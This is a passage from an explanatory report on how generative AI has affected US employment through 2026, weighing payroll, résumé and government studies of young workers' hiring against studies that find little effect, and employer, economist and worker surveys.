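| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 points | +24.5 points |

The survey's overall gap is small enough to be due to chance. The two sources match closely in office industries and differ most in schools, hospitals and government. The Census Bureau's 2024 change to the survey's weighting explains some of the difference, but not most of it. It is therefore safer to say that young workers lost ground in exposed office jobs than to apply the 19% to the whole economy.

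Estimates that compare workers within the same firm, which once supplied the study's headline figure of a 13% relative decline, have also become less stable. They still point in the same direction but now depend more on how the researchers set up the calculation. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen write in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers Has Widened to 19%* (2026) that this raises legitimate questions about how much of the pattern AI caused, and they call their results descriptive rather than causal.

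### Junior staff at firms that adopt AI

An occupation can be highly exposed to AI even at a company that doesn't use it. Hosseini and Lichtinger avoided this problem by comparing firms. They used LinkedIn résumés and job postings covering about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms from 2015 to 2025. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work or to run it there. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so. These were under 4% of the firms, but they are large and account for about 16% of the jobs.

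Junior employment followed parallel trends at firms that adopted AI and at other firms from 2015 to 2022. It then fell at the adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to the other firms. Senior employment had no similar break in trend. A triple difference that compares junior with senior staff inside the same firm also gives about 9%.

As in the payroll data, the cause was slower hiring. Juniors at adopting firms became less likely to leave than juniors elsewhere, but the fall in hiring was much larger.

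Firms that adopt AI are not a random group, so they might have reacted differently from other firms to higher interest rates or the technology bust. Hosseini and Lichtinger ran several tests for this. The decline remained when they allowed juniors and seniors in each industry to follow separate trends. They also found no sign that junior employment at adopters had been more sensitive to past surprises in interest rates.

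The timing of the decline is harder to explain. Junior employment began to fall in the first quarter of 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release, when few companies could have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring because of what they expected AI to do. But when they aligned firms by the date of their first AI posting, they found no significant decline in the eight quarters before it. If firms had cut hiring in early 2023 in anticipation, those that first posted in 2024 should have shown a decline before they posted. Both results point to fewer juniors after adoption, but they imply different dates for when the decline began.

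Offshoring could explain this result too. A company that adopts AI may be reorganizing in other ways, and if it sent junior work abroad, it would drop those tasks from its American job postings. The study also puts firms whose staff use chatbots without an official plan in the comparison group, which probably makes the measured effect too small.

Swedish research has found the same pattern under very different employment law. ProMarket reported that employers with high AI exposure had hired fewer 22- to 25-year-olds, while departures had changed only about a quarter as much. Swedish rules generally protect the longest-serving staff and make dismissals harder, so one would expect employers there to adjust through hiring. American employers can dismiss people much more easily but seem to have adjusted the same way. The difficulty of dismissing staff is therefore unlikely to be the only reason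 that hiring falls first.

### Government records and Federal Reserve research

Studies that use government data don't depend on whether ADP's clients or LinkedIn's users are typical. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, uses records that match workers with their employers. The records don't list occupations, so Tucker compared industries within each state. In the fifth of industries most exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. It stayed stable in less exposed industries.

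The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but the number of hires had recovered less, because the rate is hires divided by employment and employment had shrunk. A firm that used to hire 100 people a year for a staff of 1,000 and now hires 88 for a staff of 880 has the same hiring rate of 10%.

Tucker estimated that interest rates could explain up to a quarter of the relative fall in employment, or about 3 of the 12 points. Some trends had already shifted around the start of the pandemic, as in the ADP data. In Tucker's favor, when ChatGPT came out, employers abruptly cut back on replacing young workers who left, compared with older workers in the same industries. A gradual change such as the spread of remote work would not produce a sudden break at that date. But companies had hardly begun to use the software by then, which raises the same doubt as Hosseini and Lichtinger's results.

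Another Census Bureau paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), compared new graduates by college major. For those with the most exposed majors, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. This helps reconcile the result with the ADP study, which found little difference in base pay between exposed and less exposed jobs. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop earns much less than expected, even if neither software firms nor shops have changed what they pay.

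In *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, Atkinson and Yamco (2026) of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas similarly found that employment had fallen more in occupations more exposed to AI, but only among younger workers. This was mainly because fewer people were entering these jobs from outside the workforce, as students do when they graduate. Layoffs contributed less. Atkinson and Yamco concluded that AI had raised the national unemployment rate only slightly, though that rate leaves out people who never started looking for work.

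The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* also found that AI's effects were concentrated among people entering the labor market.

Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York put more weight on remote work. Higher Ed Dive reported their finding that unemployment had risen by a percentage point for younger workers in jobs that people can do remotely, but fallen slightly for older workers in those jobs. Younger workers did better in in-person jobs. The researchers attribute this to companies being less willing to train beginners whom they rarely meet.

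Remote work would produce the same age pattern as AI, so it is a better rival explanation than interest rates. In the ADP data, adjusting for remote work reduces the gap only from 17.9 to 15.2 points. But a study of résumés and job postings by Lambert and Schindler found that the same adjustment considerably weakened the link with AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated that analysis on their own data and still found an effect of AI exposure, so the disagreement seems to come from the data or from how each team identifies junior workers.

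Anthropic, which makes Claude, has also published a study. According to a summary by the website State of AI, the monthly chance that a young worker would start a job in an exposed occupation fell by about half a percentage point, or 14%, after ChatGPT's release. Workers over 25 showed no similar drop. Anthropic describes the result as barely statistically significant, so it is best read as weak support for the larger studies.

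### The missing white-collar jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US, a group that former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo helped to found, estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if white-collar employment had kept growing along its 2005–2019 path. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, reported that white-collar employment was about 31.9 million, compared with about 33.4 million on that path. It had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

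The report says that employers never hired the missing workers. It also found that entry-level jobs' share of postings in industries that use AI widely was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021 in the year to June 2026, while the share in the broader economy had hardly changed.

Unlike the gaps above, the 1.5 million figure compares white-collar jobs with their own past, so it depends heavily on which past period is used. Gad Levanon, the institute's chief economist, had earlier estimated a shortfall of 3 million by extending the 2015 to 2019 growth rate of 1.9% a year, though he wrote in *Three Million Missing Jobs* that a cautious reader might settle on 2 million. Over the seven years since 2019, raising the assumed annual growth rate by about 0.6 percentage points would turn a gap of 1.5 million into one of 3 million. Neither growth path is necessarily right, since no industry grows at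 the same rate forever.

According to the report, higher interest rates and the end of pandemic hiring may explain part of the gap. In Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026), Levanon pointed out that output in the main white-collar industries had kept growing while their employment fell by 1.9% from its peak in November 2022. If high interest rates had simply reduced demand for these industries' services, output should have weakened too. But output could also have grown with fewer staff if companies had hired too many people in 2021 and were slowly letting the excess go. The estimate is good evidence that white-collar hiring has been weak for years, but it is much weaker evidence about the reason.

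Job postings suggest that some of the weakness may be passing. The *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026), from the data company Revelio Labs, put the gap in postings between the most and least exposed occupations at 29% in September 2026, down from 40% in July. That fits the rise in white-collar openings in October. Because the gap narrowed by about a quarter in just two months, it must also reflect ordinary swings in how much employers advertise.

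### Studies that find little or no effect

The Budget Lab at Yale looks for disruption in the *occupational mix*, the share of all workers in each occupation. If AI were replacing people in large numbers, the share of workers in exposed occupations should be falling. A common way to summarize changes in the mix is to add up the change in each share, ignoring plus and minus signs, and divide by two. If three occupations go from 50%, 30% and 20% of workers to 48%, 30% and 22%, the result is (2 + 0 + 2) ÷ 2 = 2, which means that 2% of workers would have had to switch occupations to produce the change.

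The Lab's first report covered the 33 months after ChatGPT's release and found broad stability, according to its co-authors' Brookings article, *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse—for now*. Fortune (2026) reported that an update in early 2026 called anxiety about AI's effect on jobs "largely speculative". The most recent analysis, dated 14 October 2026, again found no clear link between AI and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

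These results are strong evidence against mass displacement but provide little evidence about beginners, who are too small a group to change the national mix of jobs much. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them were in the more exposed occupations in November 2022, so exposed young workers were under 6% of the total. A gap of 21 percentage points in a group of that size comes to at most about 1.2% of all jobs, spread over many occupations and three and a half years, so the Yale and ADP findings can both be correct.

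In 2025, Eckhardt and Goldschlag got another null result from household survey data. Unemployment had risen less for workers in more exposed occupations, according to Brookings' review of the research. The survey is much smaller than ADP's records, so it gives little information about narrow age groups. It also assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so the comparison leaves out graduates who have never worked, the people the other studies found to be most affected.

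In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) linked surveys of chatbot use to official records of pay and hours. It found no significant effect in any of the 11 exposed occupations studied, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. But the data ended in 2024, when chatbots mostly answered questions and drafted text, so the finding can't be extended to agents that complete whole projects. Comparing people who already have jobs is also a poor way to detect a fall in hiring.

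In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, written for the investment firm Apollo Global Management, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 using data on actual AI use. They found no detectable effect on employment, but a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in the most exposed occupations after 2023. They attribute this to companies holding down pay instead of cutting staff.

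The details make this doubtful. The decline was largest for service workers, at 24.3%, and top earners showed no significant effect, although language models are most useful for office work. Low-paid workers had received unusually large raises during the labor shortages of 2021 and 2022, so their wage growth was likely to slow with or without AI. The employment finding is easier to accept and matches the ADP study's result for workers of all ages combined.

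The Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a think tank focused on workers, blames young graduates' problems largely on the low overall rate of hiring. EPI's *Class of 2026* argues that high-tech industries have not had large AI-related job losses and employ only about one in ten college-educated workers. The low hiring rate surely matters, because it affects every young person looking for work, but it doesn't explain why exposed occupations did worse than others. The ADP gap also remains when technology firms are left out.

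### Where the studies agree and why they differ

| Study | What it compares | What it finds |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | US occupations by age, to June 2026 | Fewer hires of young workers |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Firms that adopted AI and other firms, to early 2025 | Fewer hires of juniors |
| Tucker | Industries within states, to mid-2025 | Fewer hires of young workers |
| Atkinson and Yamco | US occupations by age | Fewer young people entering work |
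| Burning Glass Institute | White-collar jobs and their earlier trend, 2026 | Fewer hires |
| Yale Budget Lab | The national mix of occupations, to autumn 2026 | Neither |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish workers, to 2024 | Neither |
| Edlich and Slok | 321 US occupations, to 2025 | Neither, but slower wage growth |

Hardly any of this research finds that AI has caused a wave of layoffs. The main exception is a study of unemployment claims in California, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe as suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs. California has many technology companies, so layoffs caused by AI would probably appear there first, but they would also be hardest to distinguish there from layoffs caused by the end of the pandemic boom.

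Studies disagree about whether there is an effect mostly because they look at different age groups. Those that find none mostly look at workers of all ages together, and the ADP study finds little when it does the same. When researchers look separately at people in their early twenties, they usually find a decline in exposed jobs. They have found it in payrolls, résumés and government records, so an error in one source is unlikely to explain it.

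But the studies share some weaknesses, so their agreement is weaker evidence about the cause. Nearly all of them date the change from late 2022, when ChatGPT was released soon after interest rates rose and the technology boom ended. Many also use similar exposure scores, which rank office jobs held by educated workers highest. If something else made companies less willing to train young office workers after the pandemic, the effect would show up in most of these studies and could be mistaken for an effect of AI.

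Interest rates and the technology bust now look like partial explanations at most, because the gap kept growing after both had peaked. Remote work and changes in education are harder to dismiss. The best way to separate their effects from AI's would be to follow firms that adopted AI at different times and see whether their junior hiring changed only afterward. Hosseini and Lichtinger have begun this work, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't yet check the result with ADP's payroll records, because those records don't identify employers.

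## Surveys of employers, economists and workers

Very few US employers say they have laid anyone off because of AI. More say it has led them to hire fewer people, and expected layoffs have been well above the layoffs employers report. Workers' level of concern depends on whether they are asked about their own jobs or about national unemployment. In July 2026, when job cuts fell to a two-year low, people rated their own chance of losing a job slightly below its average for the previous year. In August, their estimate of the chance that national unemployment would rise was the highest since April 2020.

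### What employers say they have done

Each August since 2024, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York has asked firms in New York and northern New Jersey whether they used AI in the previous six months and how it changed their workforce. In the August 2026 survey, 61% of service firms and 51% of manufacturers had used AI, up from 40% and 26% a year earlier, according to the New York Fed's *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026). The table covers service firms that use AI, and the expectations in it come from the New York Fed's *Are Businesses Scaling Back Hiring Due to AI?* (2025).

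| Change because of AI | Past six months, August 2025 | Past six months, August 2026 | Next six months, as expected in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laid off workers | 1% | 4% | 13% |
| Hired fewer workers | 12% | 15% | Nearly 25% |
| Hired more workers | 11% | 13% | 10–15% |
| Retrained workers | Just over a third | Just over a third | Nearly half |

No manufacturer reported AI layoffs in either year. In 2025, the firms that had reduced hiring because of AI had mostly done so for jobs that require a college degree.

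These percentages are shares of firms that use AI, a group that grew by half in a year. Among all service firms, the share hiring fewer people because of AI nearly doubled, from about 5% (12% of 40%) to about 9% (15% of 61%), although the published percentage rose by only three points. The share laying people off because of AI rose from 0.4% to 2.4%, and the share hiring more people because of it rose from about 4% to 8%. These figures count firms rather than jobs, so they don't show whether the extra hiring made up for the reduced hiring.

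Most firms still use AI lightly. At the median service firm that had adopted it, 17% of workers used it, and only 15% of service firms had committed significant resources to it. Such light use limits how many workers AI can replace, which helps to explain why layoffs were rare, but layoffs could become more common as firms use AI more.

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey samples about 1.2 million businesses nationwide, and about 117,000 of them, or 10%, responded between November 2025 and February 2026, when it included detailed questions about AI, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026). The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Employer Reports in Understanding Labor Markets* explains that the survey asks businesses whether their use of AI is increasing or decreasing their overall employment. The answers should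 therefore reflect attrition as well as layoffs.

Even so, the full working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), found AI-related decreases in employment at only 2% of firms. About 18% of firms used AI, so if the 2% is a share of those firms, it equals about 0.4% of all businesses. Two-thirds of the firms using AI used it only to help workers with their tasks. Firms that used it in more parts of the business, or invested more in it, were more likely to report a decrease in employment. This is a correlation, but it is another reason to think cuts could become more common as firms use AI more.

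On average, executives said that AI had a negligible effect on headcount in 2025 and expected an effect close to zero in 2026, according to *How Might AI Change the Workplace?* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026). Large companies expected AI to reduce their employment by 0.8%. The paper analyzed 748 responses collected between November 2025 and January 2026, mostly from the CFO Survey, which Duke University runs with the Federal Reserve Banks of Atlanta and Richmond.

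Fortune (2026) reported that 44% of the finance chiefs in the same research planned some AI-related job cuts in 2026. But the researchers calculated that these would add up to only 0.4% of jobs, or about 502,000. Both figures can be right because most of the planned cuts were small. If all the firms were the same size and the other 56% changed nothing, the average firm planning cuts would eliminate about 0.9% of its jobs (0.4 ÷ 0.44), or nine in a company of 1,000.

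John Graham, who directs the CFO Survey at Duke, told Fortune that this was "not the doomsday job scenario" of some headlines. A loss of 502,000 jobs is small compared with a total of 125 million, but it is about 42,000 a month, and payrolls grew by an average of only 67,000 a month over the year to November. A loss of that size would hardly show up among 1.7 million monthly layoffs and discharges, but it could explain a good part of the weakness in job growth.

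### How far employers' plans can be trusted

Employers have expected more AI layoffs than they later reported. In August 2024, about 13% of service firms using AI in the New York region expected to lay people off because of it within six months, but a year later only 1% said they had. In August 2025, 13% again expected layoffs, and 4% reported them in August 2026.

This test is incomplete because the New York Fed asks about AI once a year, but each question covers only six months. In August 2025, firms gave their expectations for the period up to February 2026, and in August 2026 they reported on the six months after that. Some of the expected layoffs may have happened in the half-year the survey missed. It is unlikely that most of them did two years in a row, so firms more likely overestimated how soon they would cut.

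Businesses were also too optimistic about adopting AI. In the national survey at the turn of the year, 18% of firms used AI and 22% expected to be using it within six months. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put use at between 17% and 20% from mid-December to early May, so it had not yet reached 22%.

Many companies don't have detailed plans for AI's effect on their workforce. The Conference Board, a business research group, surveyed 775 business leaders in several countries and found that only 11% of companies had fully built AI into their workforce planning (Mitchell, 2026, *Only 11% of firms have fully planned for AI impact*). Another 35% had done so for some parts of the company, and 34% were still discussing it. A layoff prediction from an executive in that last group is closer to a guess than to a decision.

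The finance chiefs' forecast of 502,000 lost jobs is harder to check against announced cuts because it may include posts that companies quietly leave empty. Employers attributed 142,393 announced cuts to AI from January to November 2026. Fortune called the forecast a ninefold increase on the 55,000 cuts attributed to AI in 2025, which compares executives' private expectations with companies' public announcements.

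The forecast is also dated, because the executives answered before the Iran war and before a year of rapid improvement in AI agents. Later rounds of the CFO Survey suggest that pressures other than AI were growing too. Duke University's *CFO Outlook Holds Up Despite Continued Tariff Concerns, Uncertainty* (2026) reported that most of the 473 respondents were still hiring in February and March 2026, though more to replace people than to fill new positions. By early June the outlook had worsened. The Richmond Fed (2026) reported that energy prices had raised costs at about two-thirds of firms, while only a third had raised their own prices. Firms that absorb higher costs have a reason to hire less that is unrelated to AI.

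### Why one poll found that 56% of managers expected layoffs

In a November 2026 poll of 1,000 full-time managers at US companies with more than 100 employees, 56% said they expected their employers to cut staff in the first half of 2027. This included 21% of managers who called the cuts definite and 35% who called them probable, according to EconoTimes' *Survey* (2026). Pollfish conducted the poll for ResumeTemplates.com, a website for job seekers. All the managers said they knew their employers' staffing plans.

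The result doesn't mean that 56% of companies expected layoffs, because large companies have more managers. Suppose one company has 10,000 employees, nine others have 200 each, and managers make up the same share of staff at all ten. The large company then has 85% of the managers. If it is the only one planning layoffs, 85% of managers will expect them, even though only 10% of the companies plan any.

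A large company is also likely to lay off somebody in any half-year, even in a good year. US employers lay off or discharge about 1% of workers a month, so a 1,000-person company with an average rate would dismiss about 60 people in six months. Without earlier answers to the same question, nobody can tell whether 56% is unusually high.

More worryingly, 35% of the managers who expected layoffs thought their company would cut more than a tenth of its staff. They made up about a fifth of all the managers polled. If they are right, jobless claims should rise clearly in the first half of 2027.

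Managers most often linked the expected cuts to weak sales or a downturn (43%), followed by AI or automation (41%). But they could choose several reasons, so the poll doesn't show that AI would cause 41% of the cuts. A manager who blamed both falling sales and AI counts toward both figures, whereas Challenger, Gray & Christmas would record only one reason for the same cut.

The outplacement firm LHH found an even higher share in a poll of 600 human resources and business leaders, 69% of whom expected layoffs within 12 months. All worked for organizations with at least 500 employees that offer severance and outplacement services. Employers that pay for such services are more likely than others to be planning layoffs, and asking about a longer period also raises the share that expects them.

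Sampling also affects official estimates of AI adoption. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compared estimates for the end of 2025. The Census Bureau's survey gave 18%, while a survey of senior business leaders gave 78%. Part of the reason for such gaps is that a simple count of firms gives a five-person shop the same weight as a large bank. When the Census researchers weighted firms by number of employees, their figure rose from 18% to 32%.

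### What economists expect

In July 2026, the research arm of the jobs website Indeed sponsored a survey of 120 economists and labor market experts. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) reported that 52% expected AI to be "at least a mild drag" on employment over the next year, a group that includes anyone who expected serious losses. Another 35% expected a net gain, and 13% expected no effect.

The 52% majority is also narrow. Several of the AI questions had between 70 and 100 respondents. If this was one of them, 52% is 36 to 52 people, and there would have been no majority if a few of them had answered differently.

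The economists on the panel disagreed most about software development, which ranked near the top of both the jobs they expected AI to reduce most and the jobs they expected it to increase most. Those who thought it would shrink tended to expect growth in data analysis and IT infrastructure, while those who thought it would grow tended to expect losses in administration, marketing and human resources. Both groups expected jobs to shift from some kinds of office work to others.

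Economists were more united about pay. Some 57% expected AI to put at least slight downward pressure on college graduates' wages over the next year, compared with 34% for workers without a degree. AI could therefore hurt workers through lower pay without adding to layoff counts.

On average, the panel expected unemployment to reach about 4.4% by the end of 2026, and even the most pessimistic quarter of its members expected only about 4.7% by mid-2027. The rate had fallen to 4.0% by November, so the forecast has been too pessimistic so far, although part of the difference is due to a shrinking labor force rather than strong hiring.

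Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave the starkest prominent warning. In an interview that Axios published on 28 May 2025, he said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and, in Axios's summary, "spike unemployment to 10-20% in the next one to five years". He gave no probability for this. Amodei sells AI, so he has an interest in people believing it is powerful, though a warning of mass unemployment also invites regulation of his company.

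Data from 2026 rule out only the fastest version of this scenario, since unemployment was far below 10% in May 2026, one year after the interview. For it to reach 10% by May 2030, five years after the interview, the number of unemployed people would have to rise by about 10.4 million from its November 2026 level, or roughly 250,000 a month for 42 months. Reaching 20% would take an increase of about 660,000 a month.

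Unemployment could rise by 250,000 people a month without a wave of layoffs. A lasting fall in hiring of about 5% from October's level would be enough, if departures stayed the same and everyone who missed out on a job kept looking. July's low job cuts are therefore poor evidence against Amodei's warning. The falling unemployment rate is better evidence that no such rise had begun by late 2026, but it is weak evidence about what more capable AI might do by 2030.

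The Indeed panel's job forecasts cover only a year, so they don't directly contradict Amodei. Its productivity forecasts run to mid-2029, which makes them a better comparison. If AI replaced a tenth of workers and output held up, output per hour would rise sharply. Nearly all the economists expected AI to raise productivity over three years, but 70% expected a modest to moderate gain and only 4% a transformative one. Most of them evidently don't expect disruption on Amodei's scale within that time. They could be wrong, because there is no economic precedent for a technology that improves this quickly.

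### What workers fear

Workers are more likely to believe that AI is reducing entry-level hiring in general than in their own field. Indeed Flex, a temporary staffing platform, surveyed nearly 2,000 workers in the United States and Britain in July 2026. Indeed Flex's *Nearly Two-Thirds of Workers Believe AI Is Reducing Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) reports that 62% believed companies were hiring fewer beginners because AI was replacing routine tasks, but only 31% said this had happened in their own field. Asked about their biggest obstacle in the job market, 30% named pay, 25% competition and 9% AI replacing roles.

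The company suggested that perception might be outpacing reality. That may be true, but experienced workers also have trouble noticing cuts in hiring. A 45-year-old accountant will hear about a colleague's dismissal, but may never learn that the firm hired four trainees instead of six. The studies of young workers suggest that some of this unseen loss is real.

The best regular measure of job fears is the New York Fed's Survey of Consumer Expectations, which follows about 1,300 household heads, each for up to a year. Respondents estimate the percent chance that they will lose their job in the next 12 months, and the percent chance that they would find an acceptable new one within three months if they lost their job now. The survey has no question about whether AI is the reason for their answers.

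| 2026 | Losing own job | Finding another | Higher US unemployment in a year | Announced job cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 15.1% | – | – | 97,006 |
| June | 14.1% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 45,849 |
| July | 14.2% | 46.2% | 42.8% | 33,429 |
| August | 13.8% | 45.4% | 44.4% | 52,881 |
| October | 13.9% | 46.5% | 45.3% | 43,994 |
| November | 15.4% | 46.6% | 41.8% | 75,321 |

The May figure is from Fox 5 NY's *As prices increase, Americans more pessimistic about finances, new survey shows* (2026), July's are from the New York Fed's *Short-Term Inflation Expectations Tick Down; Household Finance Expectations Improve* (2026), and November's are from EconoTimes' *U.S. Household Inflation Expectations Cool as Perceived Job-Loss Risk Rises* (2026). The June figures and the first two October figures are the next month's figures minus the reported monthly changes.

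People's estimates of their own risk were fairly realistic. If 1% of workers lost their jobs every month, and each month's losses fell on people at random, the chance of losing a job within a year would be

1 − 0.99^12 ≈ 11%

Layoffs fall repeatedly on people in short-term and seasonal work, so most workers have a lower chance of being laid off. An average answer of 14% or 15% is too high, but not high enough to indicate panic.

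In August, people became less worried about their own jobs but more worried about national unemployment, according to the New York Fed's *Medium-Term Inflation Expectations Tick Down; Unemployment Expectations Deteriorate* (2026). The fall in personal worry came mainly from people with no more than a high school degree and from households earning under $100,000. This pattern could reflect graduates' worries about AI, but better-paid workers had other reasons to worry, such as weak white-collar hiring.

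EconoTimes' *U.S. Households Put 45.3% Odds on Rising Unemployment, Highest Since April 2020* (2026) reported that by October people saw, on average, a 45.3% chance of higher unemployment, again the highest since April 2020. In November that figure fell by 3.5 points, while the expected chance of losing one's own job rose by 1.5 points, to its highest since March 2025.

### Why fear can rise while layoffs fall

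Workers may worry more about losing their jobs when new ones are hard to find, even if their risk of dismissal hasn't changed. In December 2025, people's expected chance of finding another job fell to the lowest on record, according to the New York Fed's *Labor Market Expectations Deteriorate as Job Finding Expectations Reach Series Low* (2026).

But fear rose in November 2026 entirely because people thought they were more likely to lose their current job. They were slightly more confident of finding another one than they had been in July, so hard job searches can't explain the increase.

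Prominent announcements of job cuts are a better explanation. Of the months in the table, people were most worried about their own jobs in May and November, when employers also announced the most job cuts. The last time they were more worried was March 2025, at the height of the federal job cuts. Yet initial jobless claims were very low in late November 2026. Six months of data from 1,300 households isn't enough to prove a connection, and some workers may have known about cuts in advance. But the pattern suggests that people respond more to announcements than to actual layoffs.

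That would be reasonable, because an announcement affects many more people than will lose their jobs. At Procter & Gamble, for example, everyone in product supply has reason to worry until managers say which jobs they will cut, though none of these workers appears in the layoff figures yet.

People may also be worried about future job losses, which today's layoff figures don't measure. A customer service agent who has watched AI improve for two years may expect to be replaced in 2028, and low layoffs in 2026 do little to reassure them. The survey's question about national unemployment covers the year ahead, while JOLTS and jobless claims cover past months.

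Worry about the future can have causes other than AI. Derby (2026), in *NY Fed survey finds Americans more worried over future jobless levels*, linked the sour public mood before the November elections to high inflation caused by tariffs and war. People answered the October survey before the government published that month's strong jobs report on 6 November. The report may be one reason they later became less pessimistic about unemployment. But in November they grew more concerned about access to credit, according to Reuters' *NY Fed finds moderating expected inflation and anxiety over finances* (2026).

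Workers' fear of losing their jobs does not seem to have reduced their plans to quit. In November, people put the chance that they would quit within a year at 18.9%, slightly above the average for the previous 12 months and higher than the 15.4% chance they gave to losing their job.
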